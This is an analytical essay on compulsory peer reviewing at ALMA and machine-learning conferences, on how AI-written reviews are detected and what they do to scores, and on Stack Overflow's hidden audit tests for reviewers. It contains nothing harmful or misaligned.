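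The threat worked in getting reviews submitted. Over five years, 8,086 proposals needed ten reviews each, or 80,860 in total, and received 80,814. Required reviewers disagreed about as much as panellists did. The typical spread in a proposal's ranks was 2.63 places among required reviewers and 2.59 among panellists before discussion, which reduced the panellists' spread to 2.40. Neither group agreed very closely, since ranking ten proposals at random would give a spread of about 2.9 places.

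The two systems also favoured broadly the same kinds of proposal. Teams from Europe and North America did better than average under both, although East Asian teams did somewhat better after the change than before. In 2025, reviewers rated most of the written comments as adequate or better but marked 10 percent as low quality. Students and postdoctoral researchers, whom the panels had mostly excluded, did no worse as reviewers than senior astronomers.

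ALMA changed both who reviewed and why they did it, and neither change seems to have done much harm. But the comparison was not controlled, because ALMA began hiding proposers' names at the same time and the required reviewers read a tenth as many proposals as the panellists had. The light load may have made up for weak motivation. Required reviewers at a machine-learning conference get fewer submissions than ALMA's did, but each is longer and needs a detailed written review, which gives reviewers more opportunity to skimp on the work.

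The European Southern Observatory had tried a similar arrangement with 172 volunteers, whose grades did not affect who got telescope time. *Change the Funnel* reports that the volunteers agreed on which proposals belonged in the top quarter about 40 percent of the time, the same as the observatory's panels. Volunteers and required reviewers therefore both did as well as panels, though at different observatories and on different measures.

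### Whether reviews have got worse

If requiring people to review makes reviews worse, the effect might be visible at conferences that have introduced the requirement. Since 2025, ICLR has required authors to supply a reviewer with most submissions. NeurIPS asked authors to nominate a reviewer with every submission that year, and could penalise the papers of reviewers whose reviews were late or poor.

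Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, measured the quality of reviews at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, using about 1,000 reviews from each conference in each year. They looked for three qualities and measured each in two ways:

- Substance: the length of the review and the number of separate points it makes.
- Usefulness to authors: how easily they could act on the criticisms, and how many explicit requests the review contains.
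- Grounding in the paper: how clearly the criticisms relate to specific parts of it, and how often the review cites a section, figure or line.

The overall score is the average of the six results, each put on a common scale. On a set of 100 reviews, it correlated at about 0.6 with quality ratings that other researchers had collected, and at between 0.5 and 0.8 with new ratings by three experts.

Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the quality of the typical review or the worst tenth. Scores rose slightly at both ICLR and NeurIPS in 2025, although the gains may be too small to matter. The lowest-scoring review came from ICLR 2019, long before the conference required anyone to review. It recommended acceptance, and its only text was "I will add it tomorrow", but the reviewer never added anything.

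This is evidence against a collapse in quality, but it does not rule out some harm from the obligation. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review publish only some of their reviews, mostly those of accepted papers, and the published reviews may be better than the rest. The measures also give credit for form, so a long, well-organised review that cites six figures but misunderstands the main theorem would score well, and AI tools make such reviews easy to produce.

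Human raters have a similar weakness. In a randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2022, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews with useless text, and people rated the padded versions higher than the originals. Authors also tended to prefer reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Both findings make good ratings harder to interpret. The novices at ICML 2020 wrote reviews about two thirds longer than average, which alone could have raised their scores. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that area chairs may have used length as a shortcut for judging quality.

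Another approach is to ignore the text and ask how well reviewers' scores separate good papers from weak ones. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, did this with five years of first-round scores from ICLR. They estimated the review noise, which is the variance among reviews of the same paper divided by the variance between papers. The noise determines the correlation between two reviews of one paper:

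correlation = 1 / (1 + noise)

A correlation of 1 would mean that two reviewers always gave the same verdict, and 0 that their verdicts were unrelated.

| ICLR | Authors had to supply a reviewer | Noise | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | 2.73 | 0.27 |
| 2024 | No | 3.30 | 0.23 |
| 2025 | Yes | 3.58 | 0.22 |
| 2026 | Yes | 3.91 | 0.20 |
| 2027 | Yes | 4.21 | 0.19 |

Reviews have become steadily less informative, but noise rose most in 2024, before the obligation. It rose because the scores of different papers moved closer together. Clear recommendations to accept dropped from 12 percent of scores to 7.8 percent, and more papers ended up near the borderline. Reviewers of the same paper did not disagree more, and the variance among their scores fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 2.27 to 2.05.

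Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers became more alike or reviewers became reluctant to give high scores. The second possibility matters here because a reviewer who has only skimmed a paper may well give it a safe middle score. Low effort could therefore produce this pattern without increasing disagreement. The timing suggests that the obligation did not start the trend, but it may have contributed later.

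Reviewers can also come to agree more without judging more accurately. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers. Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated similar score changes without giving the reviewers any new information. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3 to 57.7 percent. Real replies contain new information, so the actual process may have done better, but the rise in agreement alone would not show that.

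### How many weak reviews equal a good one

An obligation might still be worthwhile if it lowered quality a little and brought in many more reviews, because errors partly cancel out when a conference averages several scores. If each paper gets k independent reviews, the correlation between their average and the average of another k reviews is

k / (k + noise)

At the noise level of ICLR 2023, three reviews give a correlation of 0.52. At the 2027 level, they give 0.42, and reaching 0.52 would take between four and five reviews. The number of reviews needed rises in proportion to the noise, so a rule that doubled both the noise and the number of reviews would leave the average just as reliable but take twice as much of people's time.

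*Change the Funnel* uses a simulation to estimate how noisier reviewers would affect a conference that gives each paper three reviews and accepts a quarter of submissions. In the simulation, 63 percent of the accepted papers belong in the top quarter, and this falls to 55 percent when the reviewers are twice as noisy. Picking at random would give 25 percent. Much worse reviewing would therefore do real harm, but the reviews would still contain a good deal of useful information.

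Extra reviews only cancel out errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. If reviewers share a mistake, such as trusting a confident style or giving every unfamiliar method a middling mark, adding reviewers won't correct it. A shortage of reviewers can also prevent papers from getting extra reviews. ICLR averaged 3.09 reviews per paper in early November 2026, down from around four in earlier years, and had switched to a scale with fewer marks. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that these two changes did about seven times as much damage to selection that year as the rise in noise.

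### The case against requiring everyone to review

Few people have attacked universal obligations as directly as Shaochen Zhong, a computer scientist at Rice University. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, calls them a "slow-acting poison". The target is a duty on every qualified author, like the one ACL Rolling Review adopted in May 2025. The argument has four steps:

1. Many qualified authors are poor choices as reviewers, because they made only a small or highly specialised contribution to their papers.
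2. A universal rule stops them from declining, even when they know that they have nothing useful to say or no time to say it.
3. People who review against their will do the minimum needed to keep their own papers safe.
4. Reviews therefore become rushed, formulaic and detached.

Some evidence suggests that many authors play minor parts in their papers. At ICLR 2025 the most prolific author was listed on 42 papers, but nobody was first author of more than seven. Playing a minor part in a paper does not make someone a bad reviewer, and the comparisons at NeurIPS found little difference between authors and invited reviewers.

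Reviewers' loss of the right to decline is documented. AAAI, a large AI conference, told its 2026 reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their expertise. In July 2025, ACL Rolling Review began to consider exemptions for people who lacked relevant expertise, but it has since ended all exemptions.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that compelled reviewers do the minimum, which Zhong suspects but gives no data for. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that checks only whether a review arrived gives reviewers no reason to write a good one. But ALMA has such a rule, with a severe penalty, and its reviewers did about as well as invited panellists. Zhong does describe poor reviews seen at first hand, including one that criticised a new test for AI systems because existing methods performed badly on it, which is often the reason for making a test. However, the example doesn't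 show that the reviewer was compelled to take part.

The evidence for a general decline is weak too. Kuznetsov and colleagues found none in the text of reviews, and ICLR's scores began to lose information before it introduced its review obligation. Zhong explains why a required reviewer might write a bad review, but not why the harm should build up slowly, as the poison metaphor implies.

Zhong acknowledges the lack of experimental results but argues that nobody can rerun the same conference under different rules. Organisers could still learn a good deal by comparing reviews of the same paper by volunteers and by people who signed up only because they had to, since each paper has several reviewers. To isolate the effect of putting reviewers' own papers at risk, they could tell a random half of the required reviewers that their papers were no longer at risk, and have area chairs rate everyone's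 reviews without knowing who was in which half.

### Credits that reviewers can earn and spend

Letting everyone opt out without consequences is impractical, and Zhong accepts that the system would collapse. If a fifth of ACL Rolling Review's reviewers had dropped out in May 2026, the remaining reviewers' average load would have risen from 4.8 reviews to 6.

Zhong's alternative is to let people buy their way out with credit for earlier reviews. The idea is not new. The ecologists Jeremy Fox and Owen Petchey proposed a currency called PubCreds in 2010, which authors would earn by reviewing for journals and spend on submitting their own papers. Zhong's version, OpenReview Points, takes its name from the website that many machine-learning conferences use to manage reviews, and would work across several conferences. Zhong gives these values as illustrations:

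| Ways to earn points | Points | Ways to spend them | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a standard review | 1 | Opt out of a review duty | 5 |
| Write an emergency review | 2 | Excuse a co-author from reviewing | 10 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Request another expert reviewer | 50 |
| | | Attend a conference free | 100 |

Credits address both ways an obligation might lower quality. People who would review badly in a busy month could skip it, and those with spare time could do more. Credits would also give researchers with no paper under review a reason to help, which an obligation does not. Good reviews would earn a bonus, which would reward effort.

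The scheme's effect on the supply of reviews depends on how much reviewing five points would excuse. If they excused someone from reviewing a single paper, the conference would gain about five reviews for each one it lost. If they excused a whole load of five or six papers, it would gain about as many reviews as it lost, and bonuses could turn that into a net loss. For example, someone who wrote three reviews and was named an outstanding reviewer would have six points, enough to skip more reviews than they had written.

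Zhong also suggests a deposit of perhaps ten points for each submission, returned if the paper is accepted or is at least a fair attempt. This would discourage unfinished submissions. Zhong argues that reviewers can identify such work reliably, because the committees in the NeurIPS experiments agreed most about clear rejections. The overall figures support this less than they appear to, because most papers are rejected, and even committees that chose at random would agree more often on rejections than on acceptances. In 2021, the second committee accepted 14.9 percent of the papers that the first rejected, about a third below the 22.7 percent expected by chance. An accepted paper's chance of being rejected by the other committee was also about a third below the random level. Keeping the deposit only when every reviewer gives a low score, as Zhong has in mind, would be safer but not foolproof,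 since on 24 papers in 2021 each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

People may try to trade review credits, as they would any currency. Zhong would ban selling points or giving them away, because a rich laboratory could otherwise buy its way out of reviewing. Francia and colleagues proposed a token scheme for journals in 2026 that would let an unrelated mentor spend tokens on a newcomer's submission. They acknowledge that this could lead to fake co-authorship, with tokens traded for a place on the author list. ICLR's rule for teams without a qualified author creates much the same temptation. To help newcomers, Zhong would instead give them a starting balance and treat their early mistakes leniently.

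The bonuses and fines are harder to get right, because somebody has to decide which reviews deserve them. Under Zhong's proposal, a paper's other reviewers would vote, an area chair would confirm the result, and the reviewer could appeal. The NeurIPS 2022 experiment suggests that such votes would favour long reviews, and reviewers who learned this would soon write longer ones. A reviewer who was judged wrongly would lose only a few points, rather than have a paper rejected.

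Zhong recommends starting with rewards that conferences already give. ICML gave free registration to the top quarter of its reviewers in 2026. A conference could award the same prizes by points, then compare its reviews with those of earlier years. This would test the bonuses at little extra cost, but it would not answer the more important question of what happens when reviewers can spend points to get out of a review.

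## Penalties for neglected reviews, and reviews written by AI

Conferences that require people to review need a way to deal with those who don't. Careless reviews are much harder to spot than missing or late ones, because somebody has to read the paper properly to find out what the reviewer overlooked. Area chairs who handle a dozen papers rarely have time for that.

This limits what a penalty can do. Suppose a reviewer saves effort worth c by neglecting a review, and the organisers impose a penalty worth L with probability q. Neglect pays if

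c > q × L

For a missing review, the chance of being penalised, q, is close to 1, so even a mild penalty should be enough. For a careless review, q may be close to zero. Organisers could try to compensate with a much harsher penalty, but a wrongful punishment would then do more damage, so they would need stronger proof before acting, and q would fall further. Severe penalties therefore mainly affect people who submitted no review or one too bad for anyone to defend.

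### Rejecting negligent reviewers' papers

In 2025 the computer vision conference CVPR let area chairs mark a reviewer as "highly irresponsible" but told them to do so sparingly. Its examples were one-sentence reviews, AI-generated reviews and reviews that missed a substantial part of the paper. Misunderstanding a paper or disagreeing with other reviewers did not count. The program chairs, who run the conference, then decided whether to reject the reviewer's own papers.

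The CVPR 2025 chairs rejected 19 papers that they would otherwise have accepted, according to ACL Rolling Review. The papers were by reviewers who had either abandoned their reviews or written extremely poor ones, some with AI, according to the announcement in *CVPR 2025 implements strict rules against irresponsible reviewers*, a post on CSPaper, an online forum about computer science conferences. The count leaves out any papers that would have been rejected anyway, so it doesn't show how many reviewers the chairs caught. CVPR kept the rule for 2026.

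EMNLP, a natural language processing conference that takes papers from ACL Rolling Review, used a narrower test in 2025. It punished only reviewers who were assigned at least three papers from the start, submitted no reviews despite repeated reminders, and never reported an emergency or a delay. Of 13,048 reviewers, 69 met this test. The chairs rejected 82 of 8,174 submissions as a result, according to a CSPaper report of their decision letter. Someone who had written one poor review out of three would not have been punished, though the chairs planned to extend the rule to people who did only part of their work.

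Some authors appealed, asking to remove the negligent reviewer's name so that their paper could go ahead. The chairs refused because this would have broken the rules on authorship. They regretted the effect on co-authors who had done their own reviewing, but pointed out that every author had filled in a form agreeing to review and that they had warned authors about the penalty. Letting teams remove an offender would have been kinder to the co-authors, but a team could then have left its reviewing to someone it didn't mind losing. One person's lapse can also get several papers rejected, as under ICLR's rule.

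A milder penalty is to withhold the reviews of an author's own papers until the author has finished reviewing. NeurIPS introduced this in 2025, along with a procedure for poor reviews. Area chairs flag a bad review, the reviewer gets a chance to fix it, and the organisers may reject the reviewer's papers if serious problems remain. Withholding reviews suits lateness because it leaves authors less time to prepare their replies and ends when the missing work arrives. NeurIPS used the harsher penalty of rejection much less often. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) mentions 11 cases in which the chairs overturned a decision because a co-author had been grossly negligent, at a conference with 20,518 reviewers.

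Organisers can also penalise people for missing steps that a computer can check. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026* (2025), a paper faced automatic rejection if its authors had not registered to review or had not completed a reviewer's checklist on time. Like NeurIPS, ARR withheld reviews from authors who had not delivered the reviews they owed.

None of these conferences compared reviewers who faced a penalty with those who did not. At the ALMA telescope, where teams risked losing their own proposals, nearly every required review arrived, so penalties like this probably do get reviews submitted. But a reviewer can protect a paper by submitting anything that looks like a review, which a language model can write in a minute.

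### ICML's two policies on AI

ICML 2026 set two policies to accommodate researchers who disagreed about whether reviewers should use AI. Policy A banned language models from every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work, and to polish their own writing. It did not let them ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline or a complete review.

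Authors could require Policy A for the review of their paper, and 29 percent of main-track papers had this requirement. About a sixth of reviewers preferred Policy A, a third preferred Policy B and half would accept either. Anyone whose own paper required Policy A had to be willing to review under it too. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either was fine, so everyone under the ban had accepted it.

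The organisers then put hidden marks in the papers, which revealed some careless uses of AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe what they found:

- 795 reviews, by 506 people under Policy A, showed signs of AI use. A person checked each case.
- 398 of these people were reciprocal reviewers. ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on them, about 2 percent of all submissions.
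- The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so no paper depended on their reviewing.
- 51 people had used AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at about 1 in 10,000. They did not claim that the 795 reviews were bad or that the reviewers meant any harm. ICML's rules also allow it to reject the papers of people who write poor reviews, but enforcing that rule would have required someone to judge the quality of hundreds of reviews, whereas the organisers could prove that a reviewer had broken the ban on AI.

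Enforcing the ban used up reviewing effort. ICML deleted the reviews that broke Policy A, so area chairs might have to find replacements. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews from other people. Agarwal and colleagues also warned that reviewers might stop responding after losing their own papers.

### Why the ICML count is a minimum

The marks could reveal only some kinds of AI use, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless cases. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI use the marks missed. The researchers surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

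| Evidence of AI use under Policy A | Share |
|---|---|
| Reviews caught by the hidden marks | About 1.5% |
| Surveyed reviewers who admitted using AI | 22.5% |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | About half |

The survey left out people whom ICML had already caught, so its figure counts only violations that the marks missed. That figure may be too low, because some people won't admit to breaking a rule even anonymously. Pangram's figure may be too high as a measure of violations, since Policy A tolerated grammar checkers that contain a language model. The marks flagged only 2.9 percent of reviews under Policy B, although 91.5 percent of the reviewers surveyed said they had used AI, mostly in ways the policy allowed.

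More than a third of reviewers under Policy B admitted using AI in ways the policy prohibited, such as asking a model for ideas or having it draft part of a review. Reviewers who acknowledged doubtful uses commonly cited too much work, too little time and uncertainty about what was allowed. A review obligation makes the first two worse because it gives work to people who did not plan to do it. Some respondents felt that their reviews were no longer fully their own, and one admitted that a model had sometimes influenced the final judgment.

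Kim and colleagues also tested whether the choice of policy affected the reviews. ICML randomly assigned one of the two policies to some reviewers who would accept either, and 940 papers received at least one review from each group. Average scores were almost identical, but reviews under Policy B were about 200 characters longer. Separately, the organisers moved a random tenth of the papers that allowed Policy B to Policy A, and these were accepted at nearly the same rate as the rest (27.0 percent against 26.5 percent).

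The experiment could have missed an effect of AI on scores, because it assigned policies and many reviewers ignored theirs. Pangram classed 48 percent of reviews as human-written in the group randomly assigned to Policy A and 35 percent in the Policy B group. The assigned policy therefore determined whether about one reviewer in eight used AI. Even if AI had raised those reviewers' scores by half a point on ICML's six-point scale, the average would have risen by only about 0.06, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

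### How many reviews AI wrote at ICLR

The best-known estimate of AI-written reviews comes from ICLR 2026, which published its reviews online. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) used Pangram's software to sort the reviews into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. The software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write a whole review could break the conference's code of ethics.

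Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but did check it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. The detector classed none of them as fully AI-generated. This shows that it rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI, but not how well it handles text that a person wrote and a model then edited.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested that case. They took reviews from 2017 and earlier, and had language models either polish them or write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram labelled 98.3 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews as AI-generated, along with 3.1 percent of the polished ones. That error alone would not change the ICLR estimate much. Even if AI had polished every review it did not write at the conference, the true share of fully AI-generated reviews would still be about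 19 percent.

It is harder to tell whose opinion a review contains. A reviewer may read the paper, jot down five objections and ask a model to turn them into paragraphs. Saha and colleagues warn that detectors can label such a review as fully AI-generated even though the judgments are the reviewer's. A detector can also label a review as human-written when the reviewer has put a model's opinion in their own words.

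These uncertainties matter most when organisers want to punish someone. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, wrongly accusing 3 percent of reviewers who had only polished their text could mean more than 2,000 false accusations. ICLR therefore used detectors only to pick out reviews for area chairs to check, and planned to act only on concrete faults such as false claims or invented references. According to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026), it told area chairs which reviews two detectors had both classed as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could consider this when judging a review's quality, and ICLR planned to drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews from its pool.

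### Kinder scores for weak papers

Reviewers who use AI tend to give higher scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared reviews of the same paper across 10,945 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, each with at least one review that showed signs of AI assistance and one that didn't. For papers written without much AI help, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale.

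AI-assisted reviews were more generous mainly to weak papers. Where another reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted scores were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones, and the gap disappeared for good papers. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers on its own, it gave nearly all of them between 6 and 7, whatever their quality. Reviewers who used AI distinguished good papers from bad ones better than GPT-4o did alone, so they were evidently adding some judgment of their own. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may use a wider range of scores.

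Reviewers who adopt a model's scores would push weak papers towards the middle of the scale. This may partly explain why the scores of different ICLR papers have moved closer together and become less informative.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers built on more recent models, GPT-5.1 and Claude, assess 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human scores and 0.49 with one another. The correlation with human scores is not much lower than the 0.20 that Arbuzov and colleagues found between any two reviews of the same paper that year. The agreement among AI reviewers is more worrying, because they can agree strongly with one another without being any closer to what people think.

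Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. If one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 percent of the time. But this comparison favours the human reviewers. Papers usually had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average steadier, and area chairs based their decisions partly on the human scores.

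### Reviewers who make the same criticisms

Conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because one may notice what another misses. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used AI models to list the separate criticisms in each review and match those that raised the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is then

overlap = shared criticisms / criticisms in the shorter list

If one review makes five criticisms, another makes eight, and they share two, the overlap is 2 / 5, or 40 percent. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. A third review of a paper added an average of 5.46 new criticisms, down from 6.12, so it was still well worth having.

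AI use seems to account for some of this change. In those two years, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. To check whether a shared style was inflating the measured overlap, Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews without changing their points. This raised the overlap by less than one percentage point. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, perhaps because some reviewers used AI in ways that left no trace in their writing. The study doesn't show whether they did, and it can't rule out that reviewers who use AI would have made more typical criticisms even without it.

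*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used papers from *Nature* and related journals, found that replacing one person on a review panel with an AI barely reduced the variety of criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two people, but an AI and a person overlapped much less than two AIs did. The problems that only the AI reviewers raised were also generally correct and well supported.

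Reviews are less varied when several of a paper's reviewers use AI, and this quickly becomes common as the share of AI-written reviews grows. If 21 percent of reviews are AI-written and spread at random, about one in five papers with four reviews will have at least two from AI. If the share is half, more than two thirds of such papers will.

### When a human rating is really a model's

If an AI developer required people to rate outputs, they would have the same reasons as reviewers to ask a model for help. The developer would find this harder to notice, because a rating may be a single click, while a review gives a detector several paragraphs to examine. If a rater passed on a model's choice, the developer would record a model's judgment as a human one, when it could have got that judgment directly from the model with less trouble.

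Using several raters helps less if they all consult similar models. Suppose every rating has an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The average of k ratings is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters, ρ, is 0.1, ten raters are worth about five independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten are worth fewer than two, and even a thousand are worth no more than two. A developer who sees ten people agree might wrongly treat the answer as settled.

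Shared errors are especially harmful in oversight data, because developers collect human judgments partly to find mistakes that models miss. If a chatbot invents a plausible legal rule and raters check its answer with the same chatbot or a closely related model, that check may well approve the answer, and training would then reward the mistake.

Training on AI judgments may also narrow a model's own judgments. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), models trained on AI-written reviews gave ratings that varied less and wrote reviews that were more alike. The experiments covered only one family of models and two rounds of training, and more varied reviews are not necessarily better. Still, a developer who unknowingly trained a reward model on AI ratings might run into the same problem.

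AI ratings can still be useful if the developer can identify them and does not count repeated ratings from one model as independent opinions. ICML's experience suggests that a ban alone won't keep AI ratings out of the human feedback, since more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers who had accepted a ban admitted to breaking it. A developer could instead check the ratings by including some items with known right answers, as Stack Overflow does. That would catch people who click at random, but a rater who copied a capable model's answers would probably pass.

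## Hidden tests for reviewers on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow checks whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing a few posts for which it already knows the correct review decision in with those awaiting review. It calls these tests "audits" and suspends reviewers who fail too many. A conference could not easily do the same, because nobody knows in advance whether a new paper deserves acceptance.

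### The queues and their rewards

Stack Overflow created its review section because tidying up the site was dull and there was a lot to do. According to Stack Overflow's *Improved reviewing* (2011), users with fewer than 10 reputation points had written 11 percent of the content but drew more than 44 percent of the flags (other users' reports of problems). Their work drew about six times as many flags per post as everyone else's.

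The site has eight queues, which Meta Stack Exchange describes in detail:

| Queue | What enters it | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| First questions, First answers | New users' first posts | Accept, edit, send feedback |
| Late answers | Answers posted long after the question | Accept, edit, send feedback |
| Triage | Questions that need sorting | Accept, or say what is wrong |
| Low quality answers | Answers that software or users have marked as very poor | Accept, edit, recommend deletion |
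| Close votes | Questions that someone wants closed | Close, edit, leave open |
| Reopen votes | Closed questions that may deserve another chance | Reopen, edit and reopen, leave closed |
| Suggested edits | Changes proposed by users who may not yet edit other people's posts | Approve, reject, improve, replace |

Users need 500 points to enter the first queues and more for the others. To review suggested edits or low-quality answers, they need permission to edit other people's posts, which takes 2,000 points. The close and reopen queues require permission to vote on closing questions. Closing a question stops people from answering it until someone reopens it.

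Reviewers see one item at a time and can skip any they are unsure about. Two reviewers must agree to approve or reject a suggested edit, but a reviewer who improves or replaces the edit can decide the outcome alone. Other queues require different numbers of votes. The suggested-edits queue has a maximum size, and when it is full, nobody can propose another edit until reviewers clear some space.

Reviewers earn a bronze badge for their first review in a queue, a silver one for 250 reviews and a gold one for every 1,000. Stack Overflow has also limited daily reviews per person, at one time to 40 in the close queue.

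### A site with fewer questions

Reviewers now have far fewer new questions to review. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), a Chinese report based on the site's public data, gives 1,304 new questions for July 2026, or about 42 a day, compared with 207,000 in March 2014. Even if every new question entered the same queue, a reviewer who handled all of them would need six days to earn a silver badge. In March 2014, the site received enough questions for that badge in under an hour.

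In *Modernizing curation*, Hoid proposed that Stack Overflow stop closing questions altogether. In early 2026, the site's staff wrote that closing had helped when volume was high but now caused friction, and that they would adjust the review queues to suit whatever replaced it. Most replies were hostile. Several users pointed out that they close unclear questions because nobody can answer them reliably.

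The company had announced the plan to stop closing questions alongside a redesign of the site. Briefly's *Stack Overflow abandons redesign beta after criticism* reports that the company later abandoned the redesign, but it is unclear whether it also dropped the plan. The company did change one rule in February 2026, when it opened to all users an experiment that allows questions asking for opinions, which reviewers used to close (Stack Overflow, 2026).

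### Robo-reviewing

The badges reward the number of reviews, so the quickest way to earn one is to press the same button every time. Stack Overflow users call people who do this robo-reviewers. They usually approve every edit or, in the queues for new users' posts, say that no action is needed.

Reviewers who approve everything are hard to notice because they are usually right. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, examined 3.9 million edits proposed between 2011 and May 2023, leaving out those that failed only because someone else had changed the post first. Reviewers accepted 84 percent of them, so a robo-reviewer who approved every edit unread would have matched the final decision that often.

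Asking for a second opinion catches some of the mistakes. Suppose a share *a* of all reviews come from people who approve everything, and the other reviewers are always right. A bad edit gets through if the first two reviewers both approve it, or if they disagree and the third approves it. The probability of this is

a² + 2a²(1 − a) = a²(3 − 2a)

About 3 percent of bad edits get through if robo-reviewers write a tenth of the reviews, 10 percent if they write a fifth, and 50 percent if they write half. Requiring two matching votes therefore works well only while robo-reviewing is rare. Robo-reviewers work faster than careful reviewers, so a few of them can write a large share of the reviews.

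*First Post / Late Answer Robo-Review Solutions* suggests that reviews ending in "no action needed" should not count toward a badge. That would stop rewarding the laziest choice, but it would also give people a reason to find fault with good posts. Another user suggested a badge for passing three tests in a row. Someone who approves everything could earn that fairly easily. If half the tests call for approval, they have a one in eight chance of passing any three, and they can keep trying.

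Stack Overflow could also reduce the amount of reviewing. Shanto and colleagues trained a program to predict which edits reviewers would reject, mainly from the editor's record. The program flagged just over half of the edits for review, and these included 81 percent of the ones that reviewers had rejected. Reviewing only the flagged edits would save a lot of work, but if the site accepted the rest automatically, it would let through nearly a fifth of the edits that reviewers would have rejected.

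### How the tests work

Stack Overflow was using hidden tests by November 2012, and eight other sites in its network have them too. Software chooses or creates the tests automatically, and the method depends on the queue:

- **New users' posts, late answers and low-quality posts:** The bad examples are posts that the site has already deleted as spam or as extremely poor. The good ones have many upvotes and no downvotes.
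- **Closing and reopening:** A question that should stay open has many upvotes and no votes to close it. One that should be closed is, for example, a question that users closed quickly and nobody answered.
- **Suggested edits:** The software makes up a bad edit by inserting random words into a real post. It uses a Markov chain, which picks each word according to what tends to follow the one before, so the result looks plausible at a glance but makes no sense.

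The software disguises a real post by showing its score as zero and either hiding the author's name or making the author look like a new user.

A reviewer who passes a hidden test gets a message of thanks. One who fails gets a warning and some advice, and can usually carry on reviewing. Reviewers who fail repeatedly, especially within a short time, can be suspended from reviewing for a few days or more, and suspensions get longer if they keep failing. Only passed tests count towards badges.

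### How long a robo-reviewer lasts

In 2013, keen reviewers mentioned getting between one and three tests a day. For someone who reviewed 40 items a day, that would be 2.5 to 7.5 percent of them. Suppose that 5 percent of items are tests and half of those call for rejection. Someone who approves everything then fails on 2.5 percent of items, and their chance of getting through *n* items without failing is

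0.975ⁿ

For 100 items this is about 8 percent, and for the 250 needed for a silver badge it is about 0.2 percent.

But a single failure rarely has consequences, and careful reviewers sometimes fail too. The table below compares a robo-reviewer with someone who reads every post but disagrees with the official answer on one test in 20.

| Chance of failing | Approves everything | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
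| At least one test in 100 items | 92% | 22% |
| At least three tests in 100 items | 46% | 0.2% |
| At least three tests in 1,000 items | Almost 100% | 46% |

If three failures at any time led to a suspension, nearly half of careful reviewers would be suspended before finishing 1,000 items. If only failures within the last 100 items counted, the rule would suspend almost half of robo-reviewers in their first 100 items and hardly any careful reviewers. This is a good reason for Stack Overflow to pay more attention to failures that come close together.

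Including good posts among the tests also catches people who reject everything. The suggested-edits queue can't catch them this way, because the software makes up only bad edits for its tests. Someone who rejected every edit there would pass all the tests while disagreeing with most of the final decisions.

### Tests that are too easy

The made-up edits are also easy to recognise. A reviewer on Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, spotted them by their nonsense titles and the several seconds the page took to load, and rejected them almost mechanically. Anyone who learned these signs could pass the tests and approve everything else without reading it.

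The usual defence of recognisable tests is that a reviewer has to examine a post to discover that it is a test, which is what the test was meant to encourage. This is reasonable for a disguised post, where the reviewer might have to open the original page to find out, but not for a test that loads slowly, because the reviewer can recognise it before examining the post.

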